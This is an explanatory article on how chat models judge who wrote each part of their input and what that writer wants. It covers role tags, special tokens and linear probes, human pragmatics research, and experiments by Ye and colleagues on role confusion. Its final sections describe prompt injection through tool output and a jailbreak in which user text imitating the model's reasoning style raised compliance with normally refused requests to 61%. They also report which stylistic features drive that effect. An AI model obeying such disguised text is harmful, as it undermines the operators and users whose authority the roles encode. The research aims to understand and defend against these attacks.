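# Speaking style and communicative intent in language models: how models judge who is speaking and what they want

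## How a chat model receives a conversation, and what style and intent mean here

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained further on conversations so that it continues the text with a reply. To reply well, it must judge who wrote each part of the incoming text and what that writer wanted. Models can get either judgement wrong, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers ran experiments on how models make them.

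Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who wrote a passage from "how it sounds, not where it actually comes from", even though the software around the model labels every passage with its source. People, by contrast, rely heavily on what a speaker is trying to achieve. It is probably too simple to say that models go by style and people by purpose. Testing that claim requires some idea of what a model receives.

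### One stream of tokens

When someone types "What is 2 + 2?" into a chat window, they see the question in one bubble and the reply, "2 + 2 = 4.", in another. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains in *Messages and Special Tokens* that the software joins all the messages so far into a single text, which the model rereads from the beginning at every turn.

Before the model reads the text, the software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. In the vocabulary of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, the digit 2 is number 17 and the digit 4 is number 19. OpenAI (2025) prints this exchange in its guide to the gpt-oss format. The input starts with a marker that opens a message. Next come the word "user", a marker that ends this heading, the question itself, and a marker that closes the message.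 The opening marker then appears again, followed by the word "assistant". The input ends there, partway through a message, and the model continues it.

The model's continuation is 36 tokens long. The person reads only the eight that make up the answer. Another eighteen are the model's reasoning, a short note that the user has asked for simple arithmetic, and the other ten are seven markers and three labels.

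The word "assistant" at the end of the input opens the model's reply. A chat model still works by continuing text, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without this opening, some models will continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The stream is also the model's only record of the conversation. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer, except for reasoning that led to the use of a tool. If the person now asks "What about 9 / 2?", the new input contains the first question and its answer, but not the eighteen tokens between them. Software can also add text that neither party typed. For instance, when a conversation has no system message, one small model's template opens it with a line stating that the model is a helpful assistant called SmolLM.

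### Roles and what they authorise

A role is the part that a stretch of text plays in this input, and a role tag is the marker that the software puts around the text to show its role. Roles started as a workaround. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a 2020 model that, given "What is 1+1?", might well respond with "What is 2+2?", since a list of sums is a likely text. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which worked because the model had seen written dialogues in training. ChatGPT replaced these typed labels with tags that the software inserts and users cannot edit. Tags for tool output and for the model's own reasoning were added later, each to solve an engineering problem that had come up at the time.

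Ye and colleagues work with five roles:

| Role | Whose text it is | What it authorises |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company running the model, or the developer of an application | Sets rules that outrank the user's wishes |
| User | The person chatting | Gives instructions, which the model should follow unless they conflict with a higher rule |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | Gives no orders; serves as a record of what the model has said |
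| Reasoning | The model's notes to itself before a reply | Gives no orders to anyone else, but the model trusts its conclusions and acts on them |
| Tool output | Web pages, files, results from other programs | Supplies information; the model should use it and never obey it |

Companies define the roles slightly differently. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, splits the system role into one for OpenAI and a lower one for application developers, and counts reasoning as a kind of assistant message. The ranking is much the same. Instructions from OpenAI override those from developers, which override those from users, and assistant messages and tool output have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some.

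The Model Spec defines a role as the field that "specifies the source of each message", but a role tag is reliable evidence only of the channel through which a text arrived. It usually indicates who wrote the text, but not always. OpenAI describes the user role as a catch-all for data that it wants to give the model, and it lets developers send "assistant" messages that no model wrote. A person can also paste a stranger's email into a chat, which puts the whole email inside user tags. (The Model Spec handles this case by denying authority to quoted text, wherever it appears.) Even a model that read every tag perfectly would still have to do some speaker attribution, which means deciding who produced a given stretch of text.

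### Why typing a tag does not make one

If role tags are just text in a stream, a user could presumably type one. Designers of chat formats saw this coming, and their answer is the special token: a reserved entry in the model's vocabulary that ordinary writing can never produce. The marker that opens a message in the gpt-oss format is a single token, number 200006. When a user or a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens. Ye and colleagues give the example of someone who types a reasoning tag into Claude: the model might receive an angle bracket, the word "think" and another angle bracket, three unremarkable tokens in a row. To a person the real tag and the typed one look identical on the page. To the model they are different numbers. (Someone who runs a model on their own computer can of course insert the real thing, because that person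 controls the software.)

A simple rule can therefore correctly identify which role a passage belongs to. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe a rule in which the model finds the most recent special token that opens a message and reads the role name right after it. They point out that a two-layer network could carry out this rule, and current models have dozens of layers. But training may not produce a model that uses the rule, and much of the evidence on role confusion (a model's treating text as coming from a role other than the one its tag states) concerns the difference between this rule and what models learn to do.

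Formats vary between models, even those built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction markers around user messages, while Zephyr-7B, which has the same base, labels both speakers by role. Hugging Face notes that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) points out that if an effect of role labels appears across such different formats, it cannot be an accident of any one of them. A result from a single family of models, however, may reflect that family's format.

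### Hidden states and probes

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer of the network revises. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write the revision at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

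Here $h_{\ell-1}$ denotes the hidden states from the previous layer. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the stream. The MLP term transforms each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the state after attention. The word "barbecue" enters the network as the same list of numbers whether a user typed it or a web page contained it. Anything in its later hidden states about whose word it is must therefore have come in through attention, from the tags, the surrounding wording, or both. Information from both sources is added into the same list.

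Researchers extract such information with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalises the standard procedure. Researchers run a trained model on many texts, record its hidden states, and train a second, much simpler classifier to predict some property of the text from them alone. The property might be a word's part of speech or, in a role probe of the kind Ye and colleagues built, the role that the model takes a token to belong to. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. If a probe predicts well on texts it was not trained on, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

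One reason a probe's success supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw is that the probe can succeed by memorising. Belinkov cites studies in which probes extracted a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. A common check is to train the same probe on scrambled labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the scrambled ones would show very little.

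The more serious limit is that a probe finds only correlations, so the model may never use the information the probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example involving a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The experimenters broke the probe down into component features and disabled some of them inside the model. Disabling a set chosen by taking into account how the features activate flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as disabling the features that aligned best with the probe. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers therefore have to delete it, or transplant it from one input into another, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak probe that the information is absent. If deleting information changes nothing, the model may still hold a second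 copy elsewhere.

### Style, content, structure and goal

Suppose one colleague sends you a broken spreadsheet with the message "Could you possibly look at this?" and another sends the same file with "fix this". Both want a working spreadsheet, so they have the same communicative goal, which is what a person is trying to bring about by writing. Most of the research uses "intent" in this sense. Their styles are very different. Style is how someone says something, including word choice, syntax, tone and register. The literal content of the messages differs too. Read literally, the first is only a question about whether you can look at the file, and "Yes, I could" would answer it without addressing what the colleague wants.

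Identical words can also serve different goals. Nadathur (2015), in a course handout titled *Speech acts*, uses the stock example "Can you pass the salt?", which can be a question about someone's physical abilities or a request for the salt. It is nearly always a request at dinner, but it is a question when a physiotherapist is checking how far a patient can reach after an operation. Because the wording is the same, a listener has to know the situation to tell which is meant. Style is still evidence about the speaker, even where it leaves the goal open. Nadathur adds that the sentence also shows that the speaker knows the etiquette against barking "Give me the salt!" at fellow diners.

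J. L. Austin drew an older version of these distinctions. He separated the act of saying something, the act one performs in saying it (asserting something, asking for the salt) and the effect one has by saying it (persuading someone, getting the salt). "Goal" here covers the second act and the intended part of the third. The line between the first two is in dispute. Reiland's *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* recounts John Searle's objection that even the first act, as Austin described it, already includes something like asserting or requesting. Many philosophers have agreed with Searle. Literal content is therefore a useful idealisation, and experiments that claim to hold it fixed while varying the goal deserve scrutiny.

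Structure has no close counterpart in speech. It consists of the markers and formatting around a message, especially role tags. "Fix this" is a request to the model when it appears in a user message, but a note from one programmer to another when it appears in a comment in a code file that the model has opened with a tool. The speaker and the goal differ even though the words and style are the same. Edelman and colleagues divide the available evidence into content cues and structural cues. Content cues come from the style or meaning of the message itself. For example, a short instruction is probably from a user, and a block of machine-readable data is probably from a tool. Structural cues come from what surrounds the message. The two kinds of cue agree in ordinary conversations, so finding out which one a model follows requires an artificial conflict between them.

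### Two questions

The thesis that models go by style and people by purpose conflates how a model decides who is speaking with how it decides what the speaker wants. There is usually a record of who is speaking, because the software tracks which channel each message came through, but there is no such record of what the speaker wants. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that responds by deleting all the files. The rules a model works under require both judgements at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, models should follow the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions. To do that, a model has to judge both who is speaking, which determines authority, and what they want, which determines the spirit of the instruction.

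A model can correctly identify who is speaking but misread what they want, or the reverse. The assistant that empties the desktop correctly identifies its user as the source of the request. When a web page contains a hidden line ordering the reader to upload a file of passwords, a model may understand what the line's author wants, mistake the author for its user, and comply. The attack would fail if the model didn't understand the goal. Evidence that models represent intent well therefore does little to show that they can tell whose intent it is, and evidence that they confuse speakers does little to show that they misread requests.

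Comparing models with people needs the same care, since it is easy to compare a model's answer to the first question with a person's answer to the second. People seldom face the first question in the form a model does. Ye and colleagues remark that a person's own thoughts do not arrive through the ears, whereas a model receives its own reasoning, its user's requests and the contents of a random web page as one sequence of tokens. A fairer test would give people an unlabelled transcript and ask them who wrote each line, and they might well rely on style too.

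## How people infer a speaker's goal

Most research on how people work out what a speaker wants starts from the account that Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, set out in papers from 1957 and 1975. In one of his examples, someone asks "Is Gail dating anyone these days?" and a friend answers "She goes to Cleveland every weekend." The answer is literally about travel, but most people would infer that Gail is seeing someone in Cleveland.

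Beltrama and Papafragou (2023), in *Pragmatic violations affect social inferences about the speaker*, trace how listeners infer a speaker's goal to two assumptions in Grice's account. The first is that the speaker wants to get a message across and wants the listener to recognise that wish. The second is that the two are cooperating. Grice spelled out cooperation as four maxims: be truthful, give as much information as the exchange requires, be relevant, and avoid being obscure or long-winded. If a friend answers a question about Gail's love life by mentioning weekends in Cleveland, a listener who assumes the answer is relevant will infer that the weekends have something to do with her love life. Grice called a message that a speaker conveys in this way, without literally saying it, an implicature.

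The maxims are useful even when a speaker openly breaks one. Mayn's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (2026), imagines someone who asks whether Vienna is in Germany and hears "Yes, and Paris is in Portugal!" The second speaker assumes that the listener knows where Paris is, so the falsehood must have another purpose, which is to make fun of the question. A listener who went only by the words would miss this and conclude that the second speaker is even worse at geography.

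What the speaker could have said matters too. Rohde and Kurumada (2018), in *Alternatives and Inferences in the Communication of Meaning*, discuss a traveller who says that a trip to New York was "good". Listeners tend to hear "good but not great", because "great" was available and the traveller didn't use it. (This only works if the traveller is someone who would have said "great". Coming from a person who never praises anything more warmly than "good", the word tells you much less.)

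### A listener who reasons about a speaker

Grice described this reasoning in prose, and the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses it as a calculation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through Frank and Goodman's original case. A blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker wants to pick out one of them and may use only one of four words: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue", and the listener has to infer whether they mean the blue square or the blue circle.

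The calculation begins with a literal listener, $L_0$, who knows what words mean and nothing about why people choose them:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto \mathrm{true}(u,s)\cdot P(s)$$

Here $u$ is the word, $s$ is a candidate object, $P(s)$ is the probability the listener gave that object before hearing the word, and $\mathrm{true}(u,s)$ is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 if it doesn't. On hearing "blue", this listener splits the probability evenly between the blue square and the blue circle.

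Next comes a speaker, $S_1$, who picks words by thinking about their effect on the literal listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$C(u)$ is the cost of a word, such as its length. The rationality parameter, $\alpha$, sets how strictly the speaker sticks to the best word. If every word's cost is zero and $\alpha$ is 1, the speaker uses each word in proportion to the chance that it will lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" works half the time, so the speaker says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so the speaker uses them equally.

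Finally, a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, reasons backwards from the word to the object that would have led such a speaker to choose it:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

With equal priors, the listener only has to compare 1/2 with 1/3. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4.

| Object | Literal listener who hears "blue" | Chance that a speaker who means this object says "blue" | Pragmatic listener who hears "blue" |
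|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener leans slightly towards the blue square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 makes the speaker much pickier and increases the probability of the blue square to about 0.94. Prior expectations can also reverse the preference. At the original $\alpha$, a listener who already thought the blue circle more than 1.5 times as likely as the blue square would choose the circle.

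Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula splits into three factors, for truth, informativeness and economy, which match three of Grice's maxims. It has no separate factor for relevance. Extended versions of the model add relevance by having the listener reason about which question the speaker is addressing. The basic version would need a similar addition to handle the Gail and Cleveland example.

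It is hard to tell how far people reason like this, because players can often find the right answer in such a game in another way. Mayn asked participants to explain their strategies and found that people could choose correctly on visual grounds, without any reasoning about the speaker, when shown the pictures used in several earlier studies. She switched to abstract shapes and colours, which were less prone to this problem. In her reference games, people who were better at logical reasoning and at reasoning about other minds drew more of the pragmatic inferences. Working memory made no detectable difference.

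### When informing is not the only goal

In the basic model, the speaker's only goal is for the listener to end up with the right belief. Grice thought this was too narrow. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) cites his remark that the account should also cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", and changes the speaker's objective so that words can be useful for what they lead a listener to do.

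People also talk to spare each other's feelings. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, consider Ann, who has just heard Bob recite a poem. She privately thinks that it deserves zero hearts out of three. Bob has no idea how good it was, and he asks her. In their model, the value to Ann of saying $w$ when the true rating is $s$ is

$$U(w) = \omega_{\mathrm{inf}}\,U_{\mathrm{inf}}(w;s) + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}\,U_{\mathrm{soc}}(w) + \omega_{\mathrm{pres}}\,U_{\mathrm{pres}}(w;\phi) - C(w)$$

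The informational term, $U_{\mathrm{inf}}$, is higher the more likely Bob is to infer her true rating. The social term, $U_{\mathrm{soc}}$, is the number of hearts he will infer, on average. The presentational term, $U_{\mathrm{pres}}$, is higher the more her words lead him to believe that she has a particular balance, $\phi$, between informing and being kind, where 1 is all information and 0 is all kindness. The weights, $\omega$, measure how much she cares about each term.

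Ann can only manage her image because Bob is already wondering what she is up to. He has two unknowns, the quality of the poem and Ann's priorities, and he estimates both from the same words:

$$P_{L_1}(s,\phi \mid w) \propto P_{S_1}(w \mid s,\phi)\cdot P(s)\cdot P(\phi)$$

Here $S_1$ is a simplified Ann who weighs only informing against kindness. If she says "It was terrible", Bob can infer that the poem was probably terrible and that Ann is probably being honest, because kindness could not explain the remark. "It was amazing" is much harder to interpret. Ann might say it because the poem is brilliant, but if she cared only about pleasing him, she would say it about any poem, so Bob would learn nothing about his own.

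When Ann tells Bob that his poem "wasn't bad", he can't tell from her words whether she is being honest and the poem earned two hearts, or being nice and it earned one or none. This vagueness is useful to Ann when the poem was bad. She would have called it "terrible" if she only wanted to be honest, or "amazing" if she only wanted to flatter him. By choosing a mild verdict instead, she shows that she cares about both honesty and his feelings, even though she can't fully satisfy either.

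To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 Americans twelve scenarios each, covering every combination of four ratings and three goals (to be informative, to be kind, or both). Participants chose what Ann would say from eight phrases, four of them with "wasn't". As the model predicted, they chose "wasn't" more often for bad performances when Ann had both goals than when she had only one. The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices, compared with 96% for a version without the kindness term and 83% for one in which Ann only wanted to inform. Because the top two versions were so close, Yoon and colleagues relied on a Bayesian comparison that penalises models for extra flexibility, which favoured the full model over the next best by a factor of at least 50,000.

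Those participants predicted a speaker's words from a goal that the researchers had given them. The earlier *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) put people in the listener's position and tested a simpler model that had no presentational goal. In one experiment, 35 people read a remark about something such as a cake, along with a note that the speaker wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and guessed what the speaker really thought of it. They discounted praise from a speaker who wanted to be nice. When a speaker who wanted to be mean called the cake "amazing", they guessed that it was worse than average, presumably because they heard sarcasm, which the model could not reproduce. In another experiment, 45 people saw the remark and the speaker's true opinion, and rated the likely goals. They judged a truthful "amazing" to be honest and nice, and a truthful "terrible" to be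 honest and not especially mean. The model matched average judgements well in both experiments, accounting for 91% of the variation in the guesses about opinions and 82% of the variation in the ratings of goals.

So people can infer the facts from a speaker's words and goal, or the goal from the words and the facts. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits the 2020 model to language models' replies. Real politeness is probably less calculated than Ann's. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* treats it as a mixture of strategy and community convention. When someone says "not bad" because everyone around them does, a listener learns little about their goal.

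### Taking the speaker's point of view

To understand what someone wants, a listener often has to consider what that person knows. If a friend asks you for "the cup" when there are two in the kitchen, they have probably forgotten about one of them. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, tested how precisely people can make such inferences.

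Sixty adults saw pairs of two-by-two grids with a coloured shape in each corner. Above each grid was a speaker's description of one shape, such as "the blue circle". The speaker could not see one corner, which was the same in both grids. Participants had to say which shapes the speaker meant and which corner was the blind spot. The descriptions gave only small clues. For instance, if there was a second circle in the top-left corner, a speaker who said "blue" had probably seen it, so the blind spot was probably elsewhere.

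The researchers compared people's answers with two models. One modelled the speaker's choice of words, roughly as the Rational Speech Act model does. The other assumed only that speakers talk about things they can see. On the location of the blind spot, people's average judgements correlated at 0.95 with the model that used word choice and at 0.56 with the simpler one. On which shape the speaker meant, both models scored 0.99, because most of the descriptions fitted only one shape, so a listener could often identify it without thinking about the speaker's mind.

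The 0.95 correlation is for average judgements, and the typical individual's judgements correlated at only 0.59 with the same model. Participants also had unlimited time, and the researchers asked them directly what the speaker could see. The result is good evidence that people can reason this way, but weaker evidence that they do so during a conversation.

People infer a speaker's goal less well in the director task, where a director asks a partner to move objects around a grid. Curtains or barriers hide some squares from the director but not from the partner. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) reports an online version with 116 pairs. On one trial, the partner could see a cassette tape in the open and a roll of tape in a square curtained off from the director. A director who asked for "the tape" could only mean the cassette, and the partner had enough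 information to work that out. When the instructions were scripted to match those of a well-known 2003 experiment, partners went for the hidden object on 51% of such trials.

Hawkins and colleagues argue that the script caused some of the errors. When directors could choose their own words, they tended to be more specific, and the error rate fell to 20%. In a separate experiment with 83 pairs, speakers used an average of 1.25 extra words when curtains might be hiding something from them. Listeners may therefore have reasonably expected more help than the scripted director gave. They also adjusted over time, with errors across both conditions falling from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. This is a fair defence of the listeners, though 30% is still high given that they received feedback after every mistake.

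Other versions of the task produce far fewer errors. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, asked people to click on things like "the largest blue mug" when the largest one stood behind a barrier. People who had to consider what the director could see chose the blocked object on 15.8% of the test trials. People who saw no director, and followed a rule about the barriers that gave the same kind of answer, did so on 3.1%. Working out a viewpoint seems to lead to more errors than following a rule. This isn't settled, because *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* reports the opposite, as its title indicates.

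How often people are egocentric depends on the set-up, with rates ranging from 3% to 51%, but the tendency turns up repeatedly. *Perspective-taking across cultures* found Taiwanese adults as egocentric as British ones in a modified director task. The tendency doesn't appear to come from ignorance about other minds. According to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, adults have little trouble with tests of whether they understand that other people can know less than they do, but they vary a great deal in whether they use that understanding when someone is talking to them.

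### What people take from style

Besides words and situations, people also consider how someone talks, since manner can be evidence of a goal. According to Rohde and Kurumada, the gap between turns in conversation is often 200 milliseconds or less. They suggest that even a delay of under a second after "I love you" can therefore convey part of the answer, because someone who felt the same way would be less likely to hesitate.

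Interpreting intonation may be a separate ability. Nautilus' *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines* (2025) reports a study by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues, who gave 376 people eight hours of tests on things such as irony, indirect requests and white lies. People's strengths fell into three groups: understanding social conventions, interpreting intonation, and reasoning about causes from knowledge of the world. The researchers found the same grouping in another 400 people. This suggests that people normally use the sound of a voice to help infer what someone means.

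Some inferences from style don't depend on what the speaker is trying to convey. Listeners use accent, pronunciation and phrasing to judge a person's background and character, and Beltrama and Papafragou stress that listeners do this whether or not the speaker intended it. A listener can infer from a regional accent where someone grew up without assuming the speaker meant to reveal it, whereas an implicature depends on the listener assuming an intention.

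These impressions of the speaker influence how listeners interpret the message. Mayn cites experiments in which interpretations changed with the speaker's persona, accent or command of the language. In her own experiments, people took the same ambiguous message either literally or as an implicature, depending on how competent and cooperative they thought the speaker was. Impressions of the speaker also affect blame. Beltrama and Papafragou describe earlier findings that listeners think less of a speaker who gives too little information, but only if they can attribute this to unwillingness. They blame a native speaker more than a non-native speaker, who may have lacked the words.

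Not all of this is bias. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez ran a second experiment in which participants spent three rounds learning one speaker's habits. Some speakers used a size word only when they needed it, some called things "large" or "small" every time, and others fell between these extremes. In the fourth round, every speaker said "the small triangle". Participants who had met a terse speaker concluded that this person could see a second triangle, and used that to work out an ambiguous description in the fifth round. Participants who had met a wordy speaker drew no such conclusion, and results for the other groups were intermediate. Participants thus used a speaker's style to decide how much to infer from a word. An accent is presumably a much worse guide to someone's competence than three rounds of descriptions are to their speaking habits, but listeners seem to use both kinds of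 evidence in the same way.

### Remembering who said it

In all of these experiments, people knew who was speaking. They lose that advantage when they recall a conversation later. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), a review that shaped later research, set out a framework for how people judge where remembered information came from. Its central claim, as *Monitoring what is real* summarises it, is that memories carry no labels stating their source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. If you remember hearing a news story but remember no pictures, you will probably decide that it was on the radio and not on television.

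People separate their own thoughts from outside events in the same way. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of imagined or planned events typically contain less perceptual detail and more traces of mental effort than memories of real events. General knowledge also helps. Someone who remembers a conversation with a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined the conversation.

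Because the evidence is indirect, the errors follow a pattern. People confuse similar sources more often than dissimilar ones, and do worse after a long delay, according to *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*. Participants in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* sometimes remembered doing actions they had only watched, or watching actions they had done. The two kinds of memory have a lot in common, including the body parts and movements involved, so they are hard to tell apart by their qualities.

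An error of this kind can be expensive. LibreTexts' online textbook *Source Monitoring* recounts the case of George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" had almost the same melody as an earlier song by another composer. Harrison said he had been unaware of the similarity, and the judge ruled that the copying was unintentional. If so, he had mistaken someone else's tune for his own. A model makes a similar error when it treats a stranger's text as its own reasoning, and researchers have since given source-monitoring tests to language models.

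This comparison is a little too generous to chat models, because their input has role tags, whereas Harrison's memory had no label he could check. The director task is a closer match for a model that neglects its tags, because the curtains were in plain view and partners given scripted instructions still went for the object behind them about half the time. Evidently, people can overlook reliable information about a speaker when something more noticeable conflicts with it.

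Surface cues influence people too, but people have more sources of information than language models do. A listener can usually see who is talking or hear where the voice is coming from, and may have known the speaker for years. People also weigh cues differently. They give a lot of weight to what a speaker knows and wants, and they can learn to discount a habit of speech that carries no information.

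## Measuring which speaker a model takes a text to come from

If you move an instruction from the system message to the user message, a chat model should give it less weight. Researchers have tried such swaps, and the output often stays the same. Ye and colleagues point out that the model may have mistaken whose instruction it was, or it may have identified the role correctly and ignored it. Both would produce the same replies, so Ye and colleagues looked inside the model with a role probe to distinguish the two.

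### A probe trained on text with no speaker

Training a role probe on real chats would make its results hard to interpret. In those chats, the text inside user tags is mostly questions and requests, and the text inside reasoning tags sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe could label nearly all of it correctly by learning these styles, without detecting any effect of the tags. If it then labelled a question inside tool tags as user text, it would be unclear whether the model had made the mistake or only the probe had.

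Ye and colleagues therefore used text with no natural role. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from two large collections of web text and made five copies of each passage, each inside a different role's tags. One of their examples is a line advertising a barbecue class for beginners. The line is identical in all five copies, so any consistent difference between the hidden states for the word "BBQ" must come from the tags.

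A probe could still have learned to identify the role from a passage's position. Many models put their reasoning inside the assistant's message, before the reply, so the reply appears later in the stream. The researchers put random filler into the reasoning block before each assistant passage, and matching filler at the start of the other copies, so that position did not indicate the role. They also discarded the hidden states of the tags themselves.

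The probe has one set of weights $w_r$ and one constant $b_r$ for each role $r$. For a token with hidden state $h_t$, it computes

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

The probe gives each token a percentage for each role, and these add up to 100. Ye and colleagues call the percentage for reasoning "CoTness" (from "chain of thought") and the one for the user role "Userness"; "reasoning score" and "user score" are plainer names. The probe has no option for "none of these", so it assigns a role even to text that fits none of them, such as a shopping list.

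They trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly report results from the middle of the network. They used a probe only if it could recognise the tags around web text it had not seen in training and the roles in real, correctly tagged chats, even though it had never seen a chat.

### A conversation about tomatoes

The best-known demonstration uses gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the gpt-oss models, and a short conversation in which a beginner in Austin, Texas asks how to grow tomatoes. The conversation has two questions, two passages of the model's reasoning and two replies. The researchers ran the same text through the model three times: with the correct tags, with no tags, and with a single pair of user tags around the whole conversation.

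| Who wrote the text | Score for | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model, as a reply | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The first column of scores shows that the probe works on a real conversation. In the second column, the scores hardly changed when the tags were removed, even though the probe had learned only from tags. In the last column, every token is tagged as the user's. The reasoning got a user score of 2% and the replies got 1%, whereas a model that tracked roles by their tags should have produced high user scores throughout.

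Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature, meaning roughly "this is my reasoning", rather than separate features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Both the tag and the style activate this feature, but the style activates it more strongly. They compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from their clothes and speech, which is usually accurate, when you could have checked their ID.

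### The same test on four models

One conversation about tomatoes is not much evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models: the two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took the user messages from two public chat collections and had each model write its own replies, so that the "assistant-style" text was in that model's style. They then wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags, as if it had come from a web page or a file.

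| Model | User-style text in user tags: user score | User-style text in tool tags: user score | User-style text in tool tags: tool score | Assistant-style text in tool tags: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

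If the models had relied on the tags, the tool scores would have been close to 100%. None reached 20%, and the user-style text still scored between 76% and 88% as user text. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones, so the models do not seem to misidentify the roles in early layers and correct them in later ones.

The tags did have some effect, which percentages near 100% understate. For gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 99.7% to 87.6% means the odds fell from more than 300 to 1 to about 7 to 1, though this conversion is rough because the percentages are averages over many tokens. A tool result that consists of an entire chat is also unusual, and its alternating questions and answers suggest a user and an assistant regardless of how each line sounds. "Style" in these results therefore has to cover everything in the text that hints at a speaker.

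The four-model test also leaves out the reasoning role. Ye and colleagues explain that every model they tried separated user text from assistant text well along a straight line in its hidden states, the only kind of separation a linear probe can find. Fewer models did so for reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b is unusually good at it. Much less probe evidence therefore supports the claim that models recognise their own reasoning by its style than supports the claim about user text. All four models are also fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can't use the method on the strongest models because it needs access to hidden states, which the companies that make those models don't provide.

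### Changing the wording and keeping the argument

The experiments so far varied only the tags, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the words while the tags stayed fixed. They started with 313 passages, all inside user messages, that imitated the style of a model's reasoning. Each passage argued that the model should grant a request it would normally refuse. They then told another model to reword each passage in more ordinary language without changing the content.

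On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. This was probably because the imitations had a higher density of typical reasoning features. Rewording the imitations lowered their reasoning score to 29% and raised their score for user, the role given by their tags, from 3% to 63%.

Text that imitates a trusted role can also gain that role's authority. The models Ye and colleagues tested complied with 61% of the requests on average when the passage imitated reasoning, and with 10% after the rewording. The plausibility of the arguments made little difference, as passages with absurd arguments worked almost as well as passages with plausible ones (60% and 63%). This is easier to explain if the models were treating the passage as a conclusion they had already reached than if they were weighing it as a claim from a user.

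The researchers also changed one feature of the style at a time. Turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard prose had the largest effect, taking the reasoning score from 79% to 42% and compliance from 61% to 26%. Changing the pronouns did very little. Replacing a single common two-word phrase lowered the score to 65% and compliance to 42%. Replacing four more phrases lowered the score again, to 60%, but left compliance where it was. (In this set of runs, the complete rewording brought the score down to 20%, not 29%.)

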